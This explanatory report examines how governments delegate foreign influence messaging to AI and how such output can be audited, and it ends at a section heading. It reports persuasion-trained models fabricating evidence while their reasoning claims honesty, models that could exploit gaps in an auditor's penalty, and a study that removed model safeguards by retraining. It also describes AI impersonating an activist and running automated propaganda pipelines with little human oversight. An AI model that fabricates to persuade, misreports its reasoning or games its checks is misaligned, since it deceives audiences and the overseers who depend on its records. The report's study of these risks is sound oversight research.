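# Auditing and controlling AI systems that write persuasive messages for foreign audiences

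## What is delegated and where the dilemma comes from

Governments spend money to persuade people in other countries. Foreign ministries run broadcasters and embassy social media accounts, and armies print leaflets for enemy soldiers. In the 2020s, some governments and companies working for them began to delegate parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, translate and converse. An LLM can write more messages, in more languages, than any ministry's staff could read. But the officials responsible for those messages still need to know what was sent in their name and be able to block messages that should not be sent.

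Delegation here means that a principal (a minister, commander or agency) hands a task to an agent (a contractor or an AI system) but stays responsible for it. The principal can oversee the task through control and audit. Control is the power to shape, hold or stop a message before or while it goes out. Its most familiar form is pre-send review, in which a person approves each message before the recipient sees it. An audit is an examination, usually after sending, of what went out, to whom, why and with what effect. It comes too late to change the messages it examines, but it can change later ones, and it is often the only way for a parliament or an inspector to learn what happened.

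Public diplomacy is a government's open communication with the people of other countries. Military information support operations (MISO), also called psychological operations, are the US military's use of messages to influence foreign audiences. Both are forms of "influence activity", which RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) defines as a deliberate attempt to affect a person's or group's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. They differ in attribution, meaning whether the recipient learns who is behind a message. Public diplomacy is open by definition, while MISO can be open or covert, with a covert message hiding or falsifying its source. RAND lists setting standards for acknowledging operations among the duties of the Pentagon's principal adviser on this work, which suggests that the military does not acknowledge all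 of them.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose a government wants fishing crews in a neighbouring country to believe that its coastguard rescues boats under any flag. The claim is true and the government is willing to be named as its source, but the crews have heard a rumour on the docks that it is false. The message has to go through seven stages: choosing the audience, drafting, translating, approving, sending, replying and measuring the effect.

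Analysts used to choose the audience slowly, by reading the local press, commissioning surveys and asking the embassy which groups mattered. They might have settled on "crews in the two northern ports" because finer divisions took more work than they were worth. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, make finer divisions easy. Yayboke, in *Channeling Augustus*, describes agents that find the sources people in a target country read, collect posts from them, keep the list up to date and suggest when and where to place a message, while people validate the sources. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI, and writes as an advocate. But some of this already exists. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes accounts it removed. The report covers an Istanbul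 technology company whose platform used census and electoral data to profile Malaysian voters across all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

Slides from 2022 by the US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) list digital presses for producing printed material for military information support operations (MISO). Every copy in a print run has the same text, so the officer who approved the proof knew what every reader would get. An LLM could write a different version for each fishing crew, mentioning last winter's storm to one and the price of a lost net to another. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci says such tailoring once took a well-paid team weeks and now takes seconds. These figures are a former CIA officer's estimate from experience, not a measurement.

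A human translator used to read each message before its audience did. A translator who knew the ports might have pointed out that a phrase about "escorting" boats sounded like a threat. Using an LLM removes the wait for a translation, but it also removes that second reader unless someone adds a reviewer. Three Iranian state-aligned operations that Anthropic describes used Claude to turn government bulletins into content in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and their plans covered 20 languages.

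Approval is the easiest stage to leave to people, and the documented cases vary widely in how much human approval they kept. Neither of the two clearest examples in Anthropic's account was run by a government. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had a committee that approved content and a chain of review from correctors to managers, even though its shared AI agent could keep producing without a user directing each session. By contrast, one man in rural Bangladesh ran a script that produced invented news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, and a second script that queued the videos for publication well ahead. Once he had set it up, the operation ran with minimal human oversight. In the coastguard example, the ministry would choose whether a press officer reads every version or reads one and trusts the rest.

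Messages can now be sent almost instantly, but it matters more that many versions can go out together. On 11 September 2025, a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, each with its tone adjusted for a different region. A supervisor who noticed an error in the first article would not have had time to stop the last one from being published.

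When the message was a leaflet, there was hardly any replying to do. Embassy staff could answer a few letters or comments, but an AI system can answer everybody, so there are now replies to approve as well as the original message. A fisherman may write back that the coastguard turned a boat away in March. The system then has to respond within seconds, saying something no official considered when approving the original message. The exiled opposition's network went furthest in automating replies. Its operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows.

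The last stage is measuring the effect. A ministry would like to know the persuasive effect, which is the change in recipients' stated belief or attitude, usually in percentage points against a control group that did not get the message. Surveys can estimate this, but slowly. AI systems make it easy to collect other numbers, and some of these are worthless. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked views and likes, but it also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. Careful researchers also often measure something other than belief. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about Ukraine's president. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. That shows what people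 talked about and looked up, which may have been the campaign's aim, but not what they came to believe.

### What the US military has asked for

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, published in August 2025, reports on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years. For MISO, the command wants a team of AI agents with specialised roles to increase the scale of influence operations. It wants this because, according to the document, the online information environment "moves too fast" for service members to engage and influence an audience adequately, whereas a program could let the command do so "in real time".

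The system would collect what people post, analyse it and respond in line with MISO objectives. It would "suppress dissenting arguments" and also write source material for friendly messages to cite, so an auditor who traces a claim to its source may find a page that the same system wrote. The command also wants access to the profiles and networks of people who try to counter or discredit its messages, so that it can write messages aimed at them. Journalists and researchers who expose covert campaigns seem to fit this description, and they have done much of the auditing so far. As The Intercept recounts, outside researchers revealed a network of accounts secretly run by US Central Command in 2022, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had run a clandestine campaign disparaging China's Covid vaccine.

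Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's responsible-AI framework requires human oversight and decision-making for all AI-enabled capabilities, and that the command's internet-based MISO does not target the American public. The first assurance is hard to reconcile with the argument for buying the system. If service members are too slow to write the replies, they are probably also too slow to approve each one, although reading takes less time than writing. The assurance and the argument can both be true if human oversight means choosing the objectives, approving a set of permitted arguments in advance, or watching the traffic with the power to halt it. Lessard's statement is consistent with any of these, but they give people very different amounts of control.

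The list shows what the command wanted but does not show that it has such a system. It appears to belong to a series of broad agency announcements, which are standing calls for research proposals. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces an earlier edition, and USSOCOM's official notice for the series places it under purchasing rules for basic and applied research. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reports that the command amended its announcement in the summer of 2025 to add agentic AI to its interests in unmanned systems. The MISO request was therefore part of a wider interest in AI agents.

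Experts disagree about whether the system would work well. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia already use AI to run influence efforts at scale and that countering them probably takes AI at scale too. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, argued that Russia's automated campaigns are poor, that earlier American ones mostly failed, and that AI makes such campaigns "stupider". Models have improved a great deal since Brooking said this in 2025. Brooking also worried that a planner who knows little about a country will rely on the AI to explain it, and that the AI is likely to say what the planner already believes. This concern has held up better. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, added that outsiders can divert AI agents from their task, so a campaign might put out material that nobody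 in the command intended.

RAND's July 2025 study takes the demand for generative AI in influence work as given and asks how to meet it. The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate commissioned the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). RAND reviewed the department's existing purchases, interviewed 18 specialists from the department, the private sector and government research organisations, and held a workshop with 24 people from the department's influence units, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. These methods are good for finding out what practitioners want and what gets in their way, but they cannot show that AI makes influence work better. RAND's conclusion that generative AI can dramatically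 improve analysis, planning and assessment therefore rests on informed opinion, mostly from people who do this work or sell to those who do.

RAND's main finding is that the department lacked investment, unity of effort and a department-wide plan for generative AI in influence work. Units were buying tools piecemeal, users lacked training, and it was unclear who had authority to do what. RAND recommends that the Pentagon's information operations office get the services and commands to define what they need, coordinate purchases and buy faster. It also recommends more training for users and decision-makers.

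Oversight of the output is a small part of the study. RAND says it focuses on administrative and technical barriers because ethical boundaries usually get the attention. It found that the department had no standard criteria for assessing generative AI tools. Flexible contracts, which RAND considers a useful way to buy AI quickly, are exempt from several federal reporting requirements and can reduce transparency. RAND also recommends that the department develop guidelines on the use of AI-generated output in influence activities, which suggests that adequate ones did not exist in mid-2025. If so, units were already acquiring the tools before adequate rules for their output were in place. According to RAND, the Army had already developed one tool, Ghost Machine, to mimic, target and influence enemy soldiers, but RAND does not describe any operation that used it.

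### What other governments are building and using

Homeland Security Newswire's *China Is Building an AI System for Tailoring Its Foreign Propaganda* describes Huanyu Zhiying 1.0, a system in development that researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou unveiled in April 2026. It simulates more than 10,000 people from a claimed 18 countries. Users test a message on these simulated people, see where it provokes hostility and adjust the wording. US Special Operations Command asked for a similar system, including models of entire societies. The developers built the simulated people from a survey in eight countries, an international values survey and social media posts. They do not say which 18 countries they cover or which data they used for each population, but the eight-country survey must leave out at least ten of the countries. An official who approves a message because it did well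 in the simulation is relying on a test that outsiders can hardly check.

The best evidence on systems in actual use comes from AI companies that caught customers using their models to influence foreign audiences. Anthropic removed an account whose user worked within or on behalf of Iran's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body with a network of cultural attachés abroad. The user had Claude produce campaign plans and ministerial documents, and described the attachés' role as being "not to be the narrator, but the director". Four other accounts supplied text to Russian state media, including Sputnik's services for Moldova, Latin America and Africa and the English newsroom of the broadcaster RT. For these accounts, Claude did the work of a sub-editor in a professional newsroom, and at least some of its text went on air. A third case, which Anthropic links with high confidence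 to officials of the United Arab Emirates, involved about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

Delegation can also involve intermediaries. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banned accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments and mainly targeting American audiences. A provincial official delegates to the company, whose employee delegates to ChatGPT, so an official who wanted to know what the model wrote would have to ask the company.

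These cases prove that AI is used this way, but they are a skewed sample. Both companies were looking for misuse, so they would not have picked up an embassy that uses an LLM to translate its signed press releases. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical. It also finds that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that content reached the most people when state broadcasters carried it. Engagement was low partly because Anthropic sees messages as they are being produced and shuts some operations down before they have an audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) is about right in saying that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion is an open question.

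### The dilemma as a hypothesis

Each thing that makes delegation attractive seems to take away something that an overseer used to depend on.

| Gain from delegation | What the overseer relied on |
|---|---|
| Speed | Time to read a message and stop it |
| Volume | Few enough messages for one office to read them all |
| Tailoring | One text that stood for what everyone received |
| Languages | Reviewers who could judge the wording themselves |
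| Live replies | A finished text to approve |

If this is right, a government cannot have the full gain and keep the old oversight. It must give up some of the gain or find a new kind of oversight. Staff who oversee messages by reading them cannot keep up with the added volume, even if the messages are of a familiar kind. RAND notes that AI mostly multiplies things influence staff could already do, and that is fair for the first four rows. But an office that can check 20 messages a week still cannot check the 20,000 now going out.

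The hypothesis could be wrong, or much weaker than it seems. The gains might be small. If a reply that waits an hour for approval persuades as well as an instant one, the government can keep its reviewers and lose little, and experiments can measure how much persuasion is lost. Or new methods might do what the old ones did, for instance by checking a random sample of messages or having a second AI system test each message against rules. These methods can also be tested by planting known violations and counting how many are caught.

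The table may also overstate how well the old oversight worked. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign and Central Command's fake accounts predate the wide use of LLMs, and outsiders exposed both. A fair test has to compare AI systems with the review governments actually carried out, which was sometimes poor.

The records that AI systems leave may be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. The operator in the Emirati case used a doctrine file to give Claude its mission in each of hundreds of sessions, and the file named the senior officials who were to receive the work. Delegation to AI can therefore give an auditor the purpose, the method and the customer in one document, which an investigator of a traditional propaganda office would rarely find. In this case, however, the people reading the records worked for the supplier. A government's own auditors would have them only if someone had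 arranged access beforehand.

All of this assumes a principal who wants honest messages and fears that the agent will stray. Anthropic reports that in one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. In that case the agent was more careful than its principal, and tighter control by the principal would have made the output worse.

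## What training for persuasion does to honesty

Models flag unverified claims because of how their developers trained them, and further training can remove the habit. A government or contractor that wanted more persuasive messages could measure how much each message persuades its readers, then train the model to write more like the most persuasive ones. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested how such training affects honesty. The models became much more persuasive, but they also began fabricating evidence in almost every conversation with a sceptical listener.

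The method was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats the process. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, an attempt counts as good if it scores above the other attempts at the same task. The model doesn't need to be shown a good answer, which is useful when nobody can write down what makes a message persuasive. But the procedure reinforces anything that raises the reward, including behavior the designers would never have approved.

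### A trial with a fixed list of evidence

The experiment is a game between two models. A sender writes messages. A receiver reads them and gives its belief in the sender's conclusion as a number, μ, between 0 and 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the change in that number:

reward = final μ − initial μ

A sender that moves the receiver from 0.1 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.5, regardless of how it did so. This reward is close to survey researchers' measure of persuasive effect, except that there is no control group.

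The cases are 1,221 criminal trials heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of them and kept 100 for testing. The sender plays the prosecutor and has three messages to persuade the receiver, who plays a juror, to convict. Each case has a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. This list lets a checker identify fabrications by looking for specific new facts that appear nowhere in the case file. In an open argument, the checker would need to know whether each claim is true.

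The senders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model played the juror, in a neutral version that started at μ = 0.5 and a stubborn one that started at 0.1. The same larger model also audited each game for 42 persuasion strategies, of which Wei and colleagues class 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies include distortion, such as presenting false information or twisting a real piece of evidence, and coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to believe or misstating the burden of proof.

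Before training, the 4B sender moved the stubborn juror by 0.49 on average and the 8B sender by 0.37. After 100 rounds of training, both moved the juror by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9 for a juror who starts at 0.1. Over the same training, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter. Throughout, the senders' prompt included the instruction "Be honest about what you present."

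One theft trial shows how the inventions arise. After the first message, the juror was at 0.45 and objected that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next message, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Any human reviewer would catch the video as false, given the era of the trial. The confession is more worrying, because only someone with the evidence list could know that it did not exist. The juror had in effect told the prosecutor what to invent, and every doubter in a foreign audience would do the same for an AI system that answers replies.

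Fabrication in general was also more common against the stubborn juror. By the end of training, nearly all games against that juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. People who distrust the government behind a message are probably more like the stubborn juror.

Fabrications also rose substantially in two settings the models had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues tested the same senders as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. For the 8B model, fabrications more than doubled. A contractor who trained a model on one campaign and reused it in another could therefore bring the problem into the second campaign.

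### Why the fabrications multiply

The simplest explanation is that the reward has no term for truth. To see which strategies worked, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games played under different prompts and compared the juror's final belief in games with and without each strategy, controlling for the prompt, the sender model and the strength of the case. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief, but so were some honest ones, including plain logical argument. These are correlations, but they fit what happened in training, where use of the first three strategies grew most.

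Honest argument is also rewarded, but training did not settle on it, probably because an honest prosecutor can run out of evidence. With a thin case, an honest prosecutor has nothing to add after presenting the seven items on the list, while one who invents evidence can always produce an eighth.

A second explanation is that the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the model from each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once as a plain question and once mid-trial, while the model was playing prosecutor. Although the later fabrications were cruder and easier to spot, models with more training accepted a given fabrication as true more often. The models also made more mistakes when playing prosecutor than when asked plainly. So some of the fabrication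 looks like hallucination, in which the model fails to recognise that a claim has no support, and some looks like deception.

The two explanations call for different remedies, and an experiment by Wei and colleagues helps to choose between them. They also trained the models to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. Poor recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and a model that can identify fabricated evidence when asked will still produce it if doing so raises its score.

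### What the remedies gained and cost

Wei and colleagues also tried three ways of steering the sender towards honest strategies. The first was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. The second was clean demonstrations, in which the sender learned, before reinforcement learning, to imitate 614 games where the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. Either the sender's own untrained version or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote these games. The third was a penalty that subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. The table gives the 4B sender's result first, then the 8B sender's.

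| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per game | What it cost or failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with forbidden list | Down 6.2% and 13.8% before reinforcement learning | Gain faded as training went on |
| Prompt plus the model's own clean games | Down 19.2% and 27.2% before reinforcement learning | Gain faded |
| Prompt plus GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Down 45.1% and 16.4% before reinforcement learning | Gain faded in part |
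| Prompt plus penalty | Down 56.7% and 55.3% after 200 rounds | Belief shift rose only 27.3% and 26.0% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's games and penalty | Down 72.1% and 60.5% after 200 rounds | Belief shift rose 31.0% and 48.5% |
| Training to detect fabrications | Almost unchanged | Did not address the incentive |

For comparison, training on belief shift alone raised belief shift by about 76% for the smaller sender and 132% for the larger one. Those runs started from a plainer prompt, so the comparison is rough, but training for honesty as well clearly removed more than half of the available gain, though not all of it. The best combination gave the two small models a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A ministry that accepted a smaller improvement in persuasion could have a model both more persuasive and more honest than the one it started with.

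The penalty removed more coercion than distortion, probably because a line such as "the probability of guilt is now 98%" is easy to drop, whereas an invented document supports the argument.

The prompt's failure matters most for auditors. In its reasoning for one assault case, the 4B model listed the forbidden strategies, including false claims, and wrote that it would avoid them. Its argument then relied on a letter that appears nowhere in the evidence. The records AI systems leave are one of the more promising ways to audit them, but an auditor who read only this reasoning would have approved the message.

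Instructions to be truthful work better when nobody is training the model against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In its ordinary form, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. Costello and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 818 people, also instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points. The effect against them was 11.0 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The share of the model's claims for the theories that were explicitly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

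A government with a true case would lose little by using this instruction, which removed most of the effect of false messages and almost none of the effect of true ones. But it did not stop the model from misleading people with accurate facts, chosen and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. The Old Bailey game has the same gap, because selective disclosure is part of the game and none of the 11 misaligned strategies covers it. In the theft trial, the penalty-trained prosecutor made a case without the invented note, and the juror still reached 0.82 by the second message. Neither message mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. The list of acceptable strategies also includes time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear, so a ministry that adopted this penalty would have to decide whether it agreed with the list.

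### How the penalty decides between two messages

With the penalty, a message's score is its belief shift minus 0.3 for every misaligned strategy the auditor finds. For example, two messages might be written to the same juror. Message A shifts belief by 0.80 but fabricates a document and misstates the burden of proof. Message B is honest and shifts belief by 0.45.

| | Belief shift | Strategies found | Score |
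|---|---|---|---|
| A, both strategies found | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| A, one strategy missed | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

If the auditor finds both strategies, B wins and training makes the model more honest. A wins if the auditor misses either one, and the model becomes more likely to write messages like A. Suppose the auditor catches each strategy with probability *p*. A's average score is then 0.80 − 0.60*p*, which is below B's 0.45 only if *p* is above about 0.58. A also wins, even with both of its strategies found, if the auditor wrongly finds one misaligned strategy in B, because B's score then falls to 0.15.

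A larger penalty could still work if the auditor missed more, but it would also make each false alarm more harmful and push the model towards bland messages. The quality of the auditor therefore limits how much the penalty can improve honesty. Wei and colleagues checked their auditor on 30 games. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts overall and 91% of those on the six most common strategies. These are good results, and it is reassuring that the games came from penalty-trained models as well as untrained ones. But the reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts while judging, which tends to raise agreement, and 30 games is a small sample. Training also favours whatever the auditor overlooks, so an auditor that is accurate on ordinary messages may become less accurate on messages from a model trained against it.

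The penalty also doesn't increase with the number of fabrications. The auditor marks each strategy as present or absent, so a message with six fabrications gets the same 0.3 penalty as a message with one. Penalizing each fabricated claim would close this loophole, and the auditor already lists the claims one by one.

### Other rewards and other audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win an audience's approval rather than to change its beliefs. Two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Meta Llama, wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people picked the version they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions. The other also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

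Dishonesty usually rose, but the increases look much larger as relative changes than in percentage points. El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts, a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In its campaign statements, disinformation rose from 5.70% to about 7%. The Llama model's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With the simpler method, misrepresentation in the Qwen model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although the pitches sold no better. That is about five extra pitches across 1,024 products, which could easily be noise.

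The effect is mostly in the same direction as in the Old Bailey game, but much smaller. The training was probably gentler. A vote between two similar messages carries less information than a belief score after every turn, and one pass of imitation changes a model less than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning do. The simulated shoppers also didn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The best evidence from real people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.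 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes AI's advantage over expert debaters to the quantity of information it delivers.

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made more checkable claims than average, and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. This means six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The increase is close to the rise in fabrications in the Old Bailey game, although an unsupported claim is not necessarily inaccurate.

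Yet the falsehoods themselves did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of pushing a model to supply more facts, because it runs out of accurate ones and starts using inaccurate ones. If so, the trade-off is less strict than the Old Bailey game implies, since true claims would persuade people just as well when there are enough of them.

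*Just the Facts* (2026) also supports this, with experiments that varied how an AI argued against conspiracy theories. The effect became credibly weaker only when the AI had to argue without evidence and reasoned counterargument. Replies kept to roughly half the length made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. That is encouraging for an office that wants to keep the number of claims small enough to check. But evidence against conspiracy theories is plentiful, and a government defending a disputed fishing boundary may have much less to draw on.

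Two other training experiments left honesty out of their design. In one, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model after every turn of a conversation, based on a simulated listener's answers to three questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuasion was effective, and whether it now felt more open to the proposal. None of the questions concerned whether the persuader's claims were true. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward. The training may discourage nagging, because the simulated listener hardens under pressure and stops responding to arguments it has heard too often, but it includes no fixed list of evidence that could be used to detect invented claims.

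Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured attitude change in 835 Americans. Training a Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments produced a modest gain over the same model without that stage (0.30 standard deviations), and a further stage that taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. Before the persuasion training, the researchers had to remove some of the model's safeguards. They started from a version that others had already modified to refuse less, found that it still refused requests to make text more persuasive, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied.

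### Picking winners without retraining

An office that never trains a model can create some of the same pressure by asking for a dozen drafts, testing them and sending the one that does best. Hackenburg and colleagues did almost exactly this in their 2025 experiments. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model, which they left unchanged, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predicting model chose one.

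For the open Llama models, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not measurably change persuasion. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, selection raised the persuasive effect by only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose between.

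Selecting the draft that tests best also creates pressure towards fabrication, but less than reinforcement learning does. Suppose one in 20 drafts about the coastguard contains an invented rescue. If invented rescues always test best, the winner of 12 drafts will contain one 46% of the time, because the chance that all 12 are clean is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%. If invented rescues make no difference to the test, the winner will contain one 5% of the time. The small drop in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests that real audiences are closer to the second case. Selection can also only choose among the drafts the model writes, whereas reinforcement learning makes fabricated drafts more common.

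That difference shrinks if the office uses this week's best messages as examples in next week's prompt, or if the supplier trains the next version of the model on them, because the drafts themselves then start to change. El and Zou's simpler method is one round of this feedback loop. An office could repeat the loop many times while believing it was only testing messages, without anyone deciding to train a model for persuasion.

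### Small models and simulated jurors

The Old Bailey numbers depend on a juror that is unusually easy to deceive. The juror is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", so it has no reason to doubt a confession note. Fishing crews who have heard that the coastguard turns boats away have good reason to be sceptical of a story about a rescue.

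Even without such instructions, models are poor stand-ins for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it changed real people's minds, and finds only slight agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. Signed confessions and forensic reports are signs of credibility, so the game probably rewards inventing them more than a human audience would. Wei and colleagues suggest making the receivers more lifelike by building on *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which supplied their trial data. That paper gives simulated receivers different rules for changing their minds, including a tendency to believe what suits them.

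There is some evidence that the results carry over. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when a DeepSeek model replaced the juror. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter sender trained against one receiver also became more persuasive to two others. The sender had therefore not just learned a trick that works on a single model, though it may have learned one that works on models generally. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%, where chance would give 50%). People are also not good at noticing falsehoods during a conversation. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-4o moved people towards conspiracy theories about as far as it moved them away, although more than a fifth of its claims for the theories were false. It is therefore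 reasonable to expect that training a model to shift people's beliefs would increase fabrication too, but not to expect the same six fabrications per conversation.

The other open question is whether larger models follow the same pattern. The largest sender Wei and colleagues trained, with about 14 billion parameters, behaved like the smaller ones, but it is far smaller than the models a government would buy. The closest evidence on large models is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not publish what it changed in training, so the cause is unknown. A ministry that switched to the newer version would have had more persuasive and less accurate messages without training anything.

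## What human approval costs in speed and persuasive effect

An official who cannot count on a model to be accurate can insist on approving each message before it goes out. Approval delays messages, and an office with few reviewers has to send fewer or shorter ones. The best evidence on how much this reduces persuasive effect comes from the 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. When they limited the AI to a person's writing speed and message length, it kept about 70% of its persuasive effect.

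### AI against expert persuaders

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the effects below are measured relative to that group, in percentage points.

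| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

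The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment, where the AI did about a point better than its average across all three experiments.

To give the debaters an advantage, the researchers let them choose the issues, offered prizes of up to £1,000, and provided a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

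In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either the AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per participant than the canvassers did.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their issues again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

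How much persuasive effect is lost to approval therefore depends on when the belief has to hold. A government that wants people to follow an evacuation notice tomorrow would care about losing several points. If it wants fishing crews to trust its coastguard next year, and the slower AI's effect fades at the same rate, the loss is 30% of 1.9, or about 0.6 of a point. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

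### An AI held to human speed

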